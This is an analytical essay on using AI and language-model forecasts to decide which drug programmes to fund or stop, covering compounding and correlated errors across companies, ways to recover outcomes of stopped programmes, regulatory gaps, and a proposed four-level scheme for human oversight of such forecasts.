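The winner's curse is a well-known version of this problem in auctions. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). The gap shows how much more optimistic the winners were than their closest rivals, but it doesn't show that they lost money. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Companies bidding against each other for a small biotechnology firm face the same problem if each relies on its own noisy forecast.

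A familiar example in drug development is a Phase 2 trial with a lucky result. Burt and colleagues cite a review that found many false large effects in early studies. Selecting drugs by their AI forecasts should cause the same problem, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The usual remedy is to pull each forecast towards the average:

corrected forecast = average + k × (forecast − average)

where *k* is the variance of the true chances divided by the variance of the forecasts. In the example above the true chances don't vary, so *k* is 0 and every forecast becomes 50%. If they varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, *k* would be 0.5. The top forecast would then average 76%, and the correction would reduce it to 63%, which is what such a programme is worth on average.

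If all forecasts are equally noisy, the correction changes what the company expects to earn but not which programme it ranks highest. If forecasts for new mechanisms are noisier, the correction can also change the ranking. For example, with an average of 50%, a familiar drug forecast at 65% with a *k* of 0.8 is corrected to 62%, while a novel drug forecast at 70% with a *k* of 0.4 is corrected to 58%. The familiar drug then ranks higher. With the same *k* of 0.4, a novel drug forecast at 25% is corrected up to 40%, which can prevent a false stop.

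Forecasts that are well calibrated across all programmes need no further correction, because 69% of the programmes given a 69% chance succeed. But selection makes forecasts too high again if a project team asks several models and submits the highest answer. With three equally good models whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, this adds about 8 points on average.

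### Multiplying small errors

An approval forecast often multiplies the chances of passing several stages. If the true chances are 50%, 30% and 60%, the chance of approval is 9%. Overstating each by a tenth gives 55%, 33% and 66%, which raises the forecast to 12%, a third too high (1.1³ = 1.33). Most companies run far too few trials to detect an error of 3 to 6 points at one stage.

Random errors partly cancel when the forecasts for three stages are multiplied together. If each forecast is off by about 10% in an independent direction, the product is typically off by about 17%. The errors are more likely to be in the same direction if one model forecasts all three stages, or if one hopeful project team supplies all three figures.

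Wrong rejections also compound across stages. If a system rejects one in five good drugs at each of three stages, only 51% (0.8³) of them get through. Burt and colleagues simulated this effect in ordinary trials. Of 100 treatments that entered Phase 2, 25 worked. Phase 2 trials with 50% power passed 12.5 of the 25, and two Phase 3 trials with 90% power each passed 81% of those, leaving 10.1. Raising Phase 2 power to 80% increased the final number to 16.2 and raised profit by about half, even though the cost of Phase 2 doubled. When only 10% of treatments worked, the larger Phase 2 trials paid off only if the cost per participant was fairly low.

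This mechanism has already distorted estimates of success rates in drug development. Wong and colleagues' phase-by-phase approval rate was only half their main estimate, mainly because the effects of gaps in the records multiplied across phases.

### Ten companies with one model

If ten companies each wrongly reject a good drug one time in five, and their errors are independent, all ten will reject a given good drug about one time in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If they all follow one model with that same error rate, all ten will reject it one time in five. Each company's error rate is the same in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own record.

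Real companies would fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that some good drugs are harder to recognise than others, with each drug's chance of rejection drawn from a beta distribution.

| Correlation between two companies' rejections | Chance that all ten reject a good drug |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Buying models from different vendors may not reduce the correlation between their errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of applicants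 for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors.

Forecasting studies also find high correlations between models, but not all of that correlation is evidence of shared mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. As with the error correlations that Li and colleagues measured, part of the 0.77 is unavoidable, because by Spiro's measure a forecaster who always says 50% and another who always says 40% would have a correlation of 1. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, but the forecasts were also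 about as accurate as bookmakers' odds, and good forecasters should often agree.

A better test is how much adding a second model improves the forecast. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions, using a score on which always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from the best combination lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the remaining models could replace it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points. Grok 4 was only third best by itself, but its forecasts were less similar to the others. With so few questions, the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

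None of these tests used clinical trials, so the danger of ten companies making the same false stop is an inference from other fields. Researchers could measure the correlation on trials using the models' answers in *CT Open*.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make the best case that the danger is overstated. They argue that if employers have a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people will be unemployed whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. They also expect drug companies to use a shared ranking in different ways, since only one company can patent a given compound. When competitors all overlook something good, a company with better information can profit from it, as Cubist did with daptomycin. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion for a model of hiring.

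These arguments work better for choosing which drugs to develop than for deciding which to stop. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if employers hire everyone above a fixed score, more people get jobs when the algorithms differ. Go/no-go decisions resemble that case, because the threshold depends on a drug's cost and value, and the industry doesn't have to develop a fixed number of drugs. The patent argument explains why ten companies won't all pursue the same compound, but not why any of them would develop a compound that their shared model rejects.

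A shared model can also stop the industry from learning. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown success rates, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option did badly early on by chance, people could abandon it permanently. Several groups that didn't share information were less likely to abandon the better option than one group that did. Drug companies that share a model could likewise abandon an effective class of drugs because its first two trials failed by chance.

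Independent judgements also have a drawback. If ten companies each have a 40% chance of funding a useless drug, there is a 99% chance that at least one will fund it, and patients will join that trial. The calculation also assumes that all ten companies get to consider the drug. That can happen when its owner is looking for a buyer or partner, but usually only the owner decides.

### Whether human committees are any better

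These errors also occur without AI. People decided to stop daptomycin and designed the underpowered Phase 2 trials that Burt and colleagues criticise. Committees don't find out how the drugs they stop would have performed, and they pick the most flattering forecasts and multiply optimistic estimates together. One company's results can also lead others to stop programmes. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies suspended more drug projects after a 2007 US law made them publish detailed trial results, mainly because they learned from competitors' failures. Many of those suspensions may have been sensible.

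Language models may have learned some of their errors from people. Spiro compared average errors across five subject areas and found that the models' pattern closely resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87, though from only five points). The overlap on individual questions can be modest, however. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the correlation between the sizes of models' and prediction markets' errors was only 0.19 to 0.41.

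AI did not create most of these problems, but a shared model may make them worse. Ten committees have different members and see different unpublished data, so their mistakes are probably less alike than those of ten copies of one model. People also seem more willing than language models to differ when they benefit from it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which human players diverged when the game rewarded it, while language models stayed as similar as before.

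How far errors build up depends largely on whether companies use forecasts to replace their committees' judgement or add to it, and on whether committee members defer to the forecast. There is little evidence yet on how far people adopt models' errors. Spiro found no clear effect on Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's launch, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a finding that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after the launch.

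AI has one clear advantage over a committee here, because a company can store a model and rerun it on old programmes with one input changed. Committee members can't repeat a past decision this way, since they remember what happened.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most reliable way to find false stops is to fund a random share of the programmes that the forecast rejects. If the company funds one in ten, each result represents ten rejected programmes. No drug company appears to have published an example of this, and the cost explains why. In the invented portfolio, ten of the 40 stopped programmes would have succeeded, so funding one at random loses $50 million on average. Funding four, or one in ten, would require $1.2 billion up front, lose $200 million on average and still have a 32% chance of producing no successes. Estimating the success rate of stopped programmes to within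 15 percentage points would take about 32 trials and lose $1.6 billion, most of the $2.0 billion that the forecast gained.

The experiment costs less near the threshold, where a rejected programme loses little on average. It also costs less in Phase 2, where Burt and colleagues assume a study costs $40 million, compared with $163 million in Phase 3. Several companies could pool their results. The experiment would have to exclude programmes stopped for safety reasons, and an ethics committee would need to agree that the remaining programmes still justified enrolling patients.

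If companies share a model, random funding has a second benefit. Suppose all ten companies can consider the same drug, and each independently funds a random one in ten of the drugs the model rejects. There is then a 65% chance that at least one company funds a drug the model wrongly rejected, and the chance that all ten turn down a good drug falls from 20% to 7%.

A cheaper method is to follow drugs that one company drops and another develops. In Vivo's *Deal Terminations Not The End Of The Road For Licensed Drugs* reports that about half of drugs stayed in development after a partner left, and about 14% won approval. Some of the approved drugs launched in territories that the ended deal had not covered, and partners leave for many reasons, so the 14% does not measure how often companies wrongly stop drugs. The second company also picks the drugs it likes best. If others develop 10 of 40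 stopped drugs and 4 succeed, the number of successes among all 40 could be anywhere from 4 to 34, because the other 30 were never tested further.

Evaluators also have to follow dropped drugs for years, because a dropped drug may still be approved. The antibiotic oritavancin had already passed through several companies when the FDA rejected it in 2008, and an evaluation that ended in 2009 would have counted it as a failure. According to The Scientist's *Lazarus Drugs*, another company bought its owner in 2009, and the drug was approved after about five more years of trials and consultations.

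Differences between companies can provide some evidence about how stopped programmes would have turned out. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions methods that exploit differences between decision-makers. Suppose two companies each have 100 similar programmes. One funds 80 and gets 40 successes, and the stricter one funds 50 and gets 30. The extra 30 programmes produced 10 successes, a rate of 33%, so if programmes with at least a 30% chance of success are worth funding, the stricter company is stopping slightly too many. This comparison takes only the effort of sharing data, but it fails if one company had better drugs to begin with.

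Analysts can also estimate the missing outcomes of stopped programmes from similar funded ones. Lenders use this method, called reject inference, for rejected loan applicants, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) adapts it. It costs almost nothing, but it assumes that funded and stopped programmes with the same recorded features had the same chance of success. If a committee stopped a drug because of a worrying result that never entered the database, the estimate for that drug will be too high.

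### Detecting feedback and drift

To find out whether forecasts change outcomes, a company can hide them from a random selection of project teams. If programmes with the same forecast do better when the team hasn't seen it, the forecast is probably influencing the result. In the invented portfolio, using the forecast was worth $20 million per programme, so hiding it for 20 programmes would cost about $400 million. Comparing success rates would also take too long, because detecting a fall from 40% to 25% needs about 150 programmes in each group. The company could instead check whether teams that saw low forecasts planned smaller trials, chose fewer hospitals or recruited more slowly. These differences would show up within months.

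Tracking drift costs much less than random funding. The company keeps every forecast, the model version and the reason for each stop, and labels a programme stopped because of a forecast as "outcome unknown" rather than "failed". It also runs a frozen older version of the model alongside the new one. If the share of programmes below the threshold jumps from half to nearly all after retraining, as in the earlier example, the company can see the change before any trial results arrive. It can then use the change to decide where to spend money on random funding, though the change doesn't prove that the new version is wrong, since the drugs may have got worse.

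Averaging several models doesn't prevent correlated errors between companies that all use the same average, so those errors need a different remedy. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, one shared algorithm that pooled many independent estimates chose better candidates than separate algorithms did. If pooling cut wrong rejections of good drugs from one in five to one in ten, each drug company would benefit. But if ten companies all bought the same pooled forecast, they would all reject the same tenth of good drugs. To avoid this, at least some companies would have to keep using their own data and their own staff's forecasts, even when the shared model has the better average score.

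## What oversight should require at each level of use

No rule appears to require a drug company to log its forecasts, keep its staff's judgement separate from a shared model's, or fund a few rejected programmes at random. Regulators oversee the evidence that a drug is safe and works, and they usually never see a company's private estimate of the drug's chances of success. A company that wants such controls has to write them itself, though it can borrow much from medicine and banking.

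### Which rules cover a private forecast

The closest US document is the FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, and it also excludes uses such as "resource allocation" as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Choosing which programme to fund is resource allocation in the ordinary sense, so the guidance appears not to cover portfolio forecasts.

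One company can have models on both sides of the line, depending on how it uses them. In the table, the patient-monitoring case is an FDA example, and the other answers are interpretations.

| Use of a model | Within the draft's scope? |
|---|---|
| Choosing which of two drugs to fund | Probably not |
| Setting a price for a company the buyer wants to acquire | Probably not |
| Deciding which trial patients can go home after a dose | Yes |
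| Supplying evidence for an approval application | Yes |
| Ending a trial that patients have already joined | Unclear, because it could affect their safety and the trial's reliability |

Even a model within the guidance's scope faces no binding requirement, because the guidance only makes recommendations and is apparently still a draft. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists drug guidances issued in 2026 up to 20 October, contains no final version. In November the FDA (2026) said that a key priority was a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI under an executive order. It is less clear who will write that framework. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Tala Fakhouri, a named contact on the 2025 draft,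 told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of the agency's AI work were now unclear.

The FDA is paying attention to simulation used in decisions that directly affect patients. Its 2026 guidance list includes a draft on using mechanistic models to choose the dose for a first human trial, and a final international guideline on model-informed drug development. A company may therefore have to justify using a simulation to set a dose, yet be able to use the same simulation to rank the drug last in its portfolio without explaining it to anyone.

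In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists a risk-based approach and a clear context of use among them. Both would suit a portfolio forecast, but McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that the principles are not formal guidance and concern AI that generates or analyses evidence.

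The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A forecast that helps a company decide what to buy also has a commercial purpose, so it might not qualify. It would still not be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) argues that most AI uses in the life of a medicine fall outside the high-risk requirements.

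The US trial initiatives of autumn 2026 do not fill the gap either. In September the FDA began a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Later that month the US health department launched SURPASS, which will fund experimental trial designs for five years (HHS, 2026). *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) reports that SURPASS seeks data analysis during trials and trials without separate phases. It also reports that the winning teams will probably include companies that predict drug outcomes by computer.

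SURPASS provides funding and sets no standard for forecasts, but it could change how they are used. KSL reported that a federal health official told Reuters the initiatives, if successful, could help create a path for predictive AI in clinical development. The department is also considering ending the traditional phased system, according to *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials as Chinese competition* (Jensen, 2026). If it did, the phase-transition base rates that now anchor most forecasts would describe a process that no longer exists. A model that guides a running trial would also affect patients directly, which would probably bring it within the scope of the FDA's draft.

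Outside commenters asked the FDA to set goals, metrics and a governance structure for a separate proposed pilot on AI in early-phase trials, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. A private forecast also lacks these.

### Standards a company could borrow

The seven-step procedure in the FDA's draft works just as well outside the draft's scope. The user defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), assesses the risk, plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

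The third step is the most useful for a portfolio. The FDA combines two ratings to assess risk. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be, whatever role the model plays in it. Model influence is how much the model contributes compared with other evidence. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which patients can skip overnight monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, so both ratings and the overall risk are high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain enough of a drug. A wrong answer would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

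A mistaken stop has the same consequence whether the forecast informed the decision or determined it. But a company can control how much influence the forecast has, so it makes sense to set requirements by level of use. The FDA notes that some risk tools also include whether the harm could be detected. By that criterion, a false stop should rate worse than an equally harmful false go because it is harder to detect.

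Medical researchers have two standards for prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a paper should report, including the data, the outcome definition, the sample size and the model's performance. It replaced a 2015 version written mainly for regression models. A bad model can satisfy the checklist if its developers describe it fully. PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, is a tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

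Both standards were written for predictions about patients, but most of their questions still apply if each "participant" is a programme. By checking whether every predictor would be available when the model is used, a reviewer would catch the enrolment figures that sponsors enter after a trial ends. Checking whether the outcome had a fixed definition would reveal that Insilico's combined trial results, company decisions and share prices. A company would have to add its own questions about language models' training cutoffs and about trials that share a drug or target.

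Banks offer rules for what happens after a model passes its tests. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out the classic version in 2011, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles to large banks since May 2024. Three of the ideas would help here:

- The bank keeps an inventory of its models, with each one's purpose and limits on its use. A drug company might find that three departments were paying for forecasts from the same underlying language model.
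- People who did not build the model, and do not gain from its approval, validate it. The 2011 guidance calls for "effective challenge", which requires incentives and influence as well as competence. A junior statistician who reports to the head of the programme has only the competence.
- Models bought from vendors get the same scrutiny as models built in-house. If the vendor keeps its method secret, the bank relies more heavily on testing the outputs.

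The analogy with banks is weaker here because drug companies have fewer outcomes to check their forecasts against. A bank may have thousands of loans that are repaid or default within a few years, while a drug company has a few dozen trials. Bank supervisors can also inspect a bank and demand changes, but nobody has that role for a drug portfolio.

### The argument for restraint

The argument against letting a forecast stop a programme by itself has four premises:

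1. A decision to stop is hard to reverse.
2. Its errors are hard to detect.
3. Validation of these forecasts is still small.
4. An organisation should not take a step that is hard to reverse and hard to check on the strength of a little-tested instrument alone.

The first premise is only partly true. Another company can revive a dropped drug, as Cubist did with daptomycin, but a pause reduces the drug's value because its patents keep running. For example, a drug might have 12 years of protected sales ahead of it, worth $1,000 million and spread evenly. If a company shelves it for three of those years, the remaining sales are worth $750 million, and the minimum chance of success that justifies a $300 million trial rises from 30% to 40%. A programme with a 35% chance was worth funding before the pause but no longer is, even if everyone agrees that stopping it was a mistake.

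The second premise is the strongest, since a stopped programme produces no trial result. The third is true at present. BioinvestGPT's public record covers seven programmes, and Fezzi's cleanest test of a recent language model covered 43 trials and concerned a different event. This premise will eventually stop being true, however, because more forecasts will be scored every year.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. In principle, a company should account for doubt about a forecast by adjusting its probability estimate, without a special rule. If a system gives a programme a 25% chance of success, and the company thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 25% or 45%, its own estimate should be 35%, and it should fund the trial at a 30% threshold. But to make this correction, the company has to know roughly how unreliable the system is, and seven forecasts are too few to show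 that. A rule against relying on the forecast alone is a crude substitute until there is enough data to do better.

A more serious objection is that human judgement does not meet this standard. Investigators' forecasts of their own trials scored no better than chance, and companies have published almost nothing about how accurate their committees are. It is odd to bar untested AI forecasts from deciding alone while letting untested committees make irreversible decisions to stop drugs every year.

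This objection succeeds against anyone who wants to exclude AI forecasts from the committee's discussions. It doesn't show that a forecast should replace the committee, because that would require comparing the two on the same programmes, and this comparison is missing. In fairness, committees should meet the same logging and scoring requirements. If the forecasts then clearly outperform the committee, the third premise is false and most of the argument fails.

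Waiting for validation can also lose money, and more patients join trials that fail in the meantime. In the invented portfolio of 100 Phase 3 programmes, the forecast that passes 80% of successes gains $20 million per programme compared with funding everything, and the one that passes 70% loses $15 million. A company that makes 20 such decisions a year and waits three years for validation gives up $1.2 billion if it has the better forecast, and avoids a loss of $900 million if it has the worse one. It should start using the forecast immediately if it thinks the chance of having the better one is above 43% (15/35).

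A forecast that would lose money if it made the decisions can still earn money if a company uses it only to rescue drugs that the committee would have dropped. Suppose the committee alone passes 80% of successes and stops 60% of failures, and the company stops a programme only if the forecast supports the committee's decision to stop it. If the worse forecast's errors are independent of the committee's, the company funds 47 successes and 32 failures. The portfolio is then worth $23.3 billion, compared with $22.0 billion for the committee alone and $18.5 billion for the forecast alone.

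Under this arrangement, the company runs 12 more failed trials than the committee would have, which at 600 patients each puts 7,200 more people in trials of drugs that don't work. And if the forecast repeats the committee's mistakes, it won't save any of the good drugs the committee would have stopped. But a company can be cautious about stopping drugs and still use forecasts now, and weaker evidence is enough for that use.

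### How people weigh machine forecasts

Requiring a person to approve every decision to stop development achieves little if that person always accepts the AI's forecast or always ignores it, and experiments have found both behaviors.

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied an eight-month tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. One group of forecasters could see a statistical model's predictions and the other could not, while both saw charts of past data. The researchers used the second group to estimate what the first would have believed without the model, and described each forecast as

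final forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast

The average α was 0.86, so people gave the machine a weight of only 14%. Suppose a committee puts a programme's chance of success at 50%, the machine forecasts 20%, and the threshold for continuing is 30%. With a weight of 14%, the committee's estimate falls only to 46% and the programme continues. The forecast would change the decision only if its weight exceeded two-thirds.

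People tended to use the model when it agreed with them, and only the best forecasters relied on it more when it was likely to do well. For a drug company, this pattern matters more than the low average. A project team that behaved this way would cite the forecast whenever it was favourable, which would make the team more confident without changing its decisions.

Even in this tournament, seeing the model's forecast sometimes kept people from improving their own. On a question about the South Korean won's exchange rate, forecasters without the model moved towards the right answer as the date approached, while those with it stayed closer to its forecast.

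Other experiments found much more deference. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, but professionals who regularly made forecasts gave it less, which hurt their accuracy.

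None of these experiments involved a portfolio committee. The tournament's models also gave numbers without reasons, whereas a current language model can write a fluent page in support of any probability, which may make people defer to it more. The studies also differed in that the radiologists saw the suggestion while they were forming their opinion. This suggests, though it is only an inference, having committee members write down their own probability before they see the model's, so that they have an opinion of their own to defend.

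A company can measure deference directly if it records the committee's probability before and after it sees the forecast:

weight on the forecast = (before − after) ÷ (before − forecast)

If a committee starts at a 60% probability of success, sees a forecast of 30% and ends at 45%, it has moved halfway to the forecast, which is a weight of 0.5. An average weight near 1 over many programmes means that the committee is adopting the forecasts instead of making its own judgement, while an average near 0 means that the company is paying for forecasts the committee doesn't use. Neither average shows whether the committee or the model is more accurate, so the company still has to score the committee's initial probabilities and the forecasts against trial results.

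Companies could also test their committees with training cases, some with forecasts based on an obvious mistake, such as the wrong dose or the wrong patients. A committee that endorses those forecasts is not checking them. Planting such mistakes in live decisions would be indefensible.

### Four levels of use

The scheme below combines the FDA's idea of model influence, the banks' limits on use, and the evidence so far about forecasts. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and others could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

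| Level | Evidence needed first | What to log | Override | Withdraw the forecast when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded but unseen | A checkable event and a fixed model version | Forecast, inputs, version, and the committee's own probability | Not needed | Repeated runs disagree widely |
| Advisory | Better scores than a matched base rate in an advance test | The committee's probability before and after seeing it | The committee may disagree, giving a reason | The improvement disappears, or the committee always follows it |
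| Ranking | Ability to rank drugs within one phase and disease area | The whole list, and which programmes got a review | Anyone may request a review of a low-ranked programme | Low-ranked programmes do as well as high-ranked ones |
| Deciding | Calibration near the threshold, more net benefit than the committee, and results from rejected programmes | Every stop, with its threshold and assumptions | A named executive outside the project may reverse it | A preset error limit is reached, or the model changes |

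**Recorded but unseen.** Any company can start at this level now, at little cost. Someone outside the committee keeps the forecasts sealed until the trial results are out. But if the system points to a safety problem that the staff have missed, that person should pass on the evidence and drop that programme from the test.

**Advisory.** The further forecasts typically are from the base rate, the fewer trials it takes to show that they improve on it. If the base rate is 50% and well-calibrated forecasts are typically 20 points away, they improve the Brier score by 0.04 on average, and it takes about 85 trials for that improvement to be twice its standard error. If they are typically 10 points away, the improvement is 0.01 and it takes about 385 trials. At Merck's rate of 46 clear cancer results a year, collecting enough results would take about two years in the first case and about eight in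 the second.

Few companies have that many trials, so most would have to rely on a vendor's record with other customers, and the vendor would have to disclose all of it. Until that record exists, a company could still use the forecast to prompt a second look at programmes the committee wants to drop. A mistaken forecast would then only add a meeting, as long as the committee still makes the decision.

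**Ranking.** A ranked list is harmless if experts eventually review every programme on it. If there is only enough money for the first ten, the ranking becomes a decision, and the company should apply the requirements for deciding. The model has to be tested within one phase and disease area, because otherwise it could score well just by ranking vaccines above cancer drugs. With 50 successes and 50 failures, an AUC of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 0.80, which is enough to justify using the model to choose the order of reviews. Koyun's test, which hides the drug, would show whether the model ranks drugs or only protocols. The company should also place a few programmes on the list at random, so that it learns about some that the model ranked low.

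At the **deciding** level, the forecast stops a programme unless somebody intervenes. No system with a public record comes close to meeting the requirements for this level. One hundred resolved trials with forecasts near a 30% threshold would give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, and the company would also need to fund some of the programmes the forecast rejects.

The company should set the withdrawal rule before the first decision, because people will always be able to explain away the latest error. For example, it could suspend the system if 23 or fewer succeed among the first 50 funded trials given about a 60% chance of success. This rule would suspend a perfectly calibrated system about 3% of the time, rising to about 60% if the trials' true success rate were 45%. Checking after every trial would raise the false-alarm rate, so the rule has to set the dates of the checks in advance.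 It also needs a second limit for rejected programmes that the company randomly selected to fund anyway.

Even at this level, the company should pause a drug's development before stopping it for good. During the pause, which might last three months, it should keep the drug supply and the data intact, hear any appeal, and ask whether another company wants to license the drug. The log will show whether people override the forecast in only one direction, for instance always to save a senior executive's favourite drug.

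A forecast should not start a trial by itself either, although a wrong decision to proceed is much easier to detect than a wrong decision to stop. Patients who enroll bear part of the risk, and an ethics committee needs to be able to examine the reasons for the trial.

The highest level is also hard to reach because vendors replace their models faster than trials produce results. A new version could be used at the advisory level if it passes a clean backtest and runs alongside the old one for a while, but the old version's approval to make decisions should not carry over to it. A company that wants to use forecasts to stop programmes would therefore have to keep using an old version unchanged, because it knows that version's errors, and accept that newer ones may be better.
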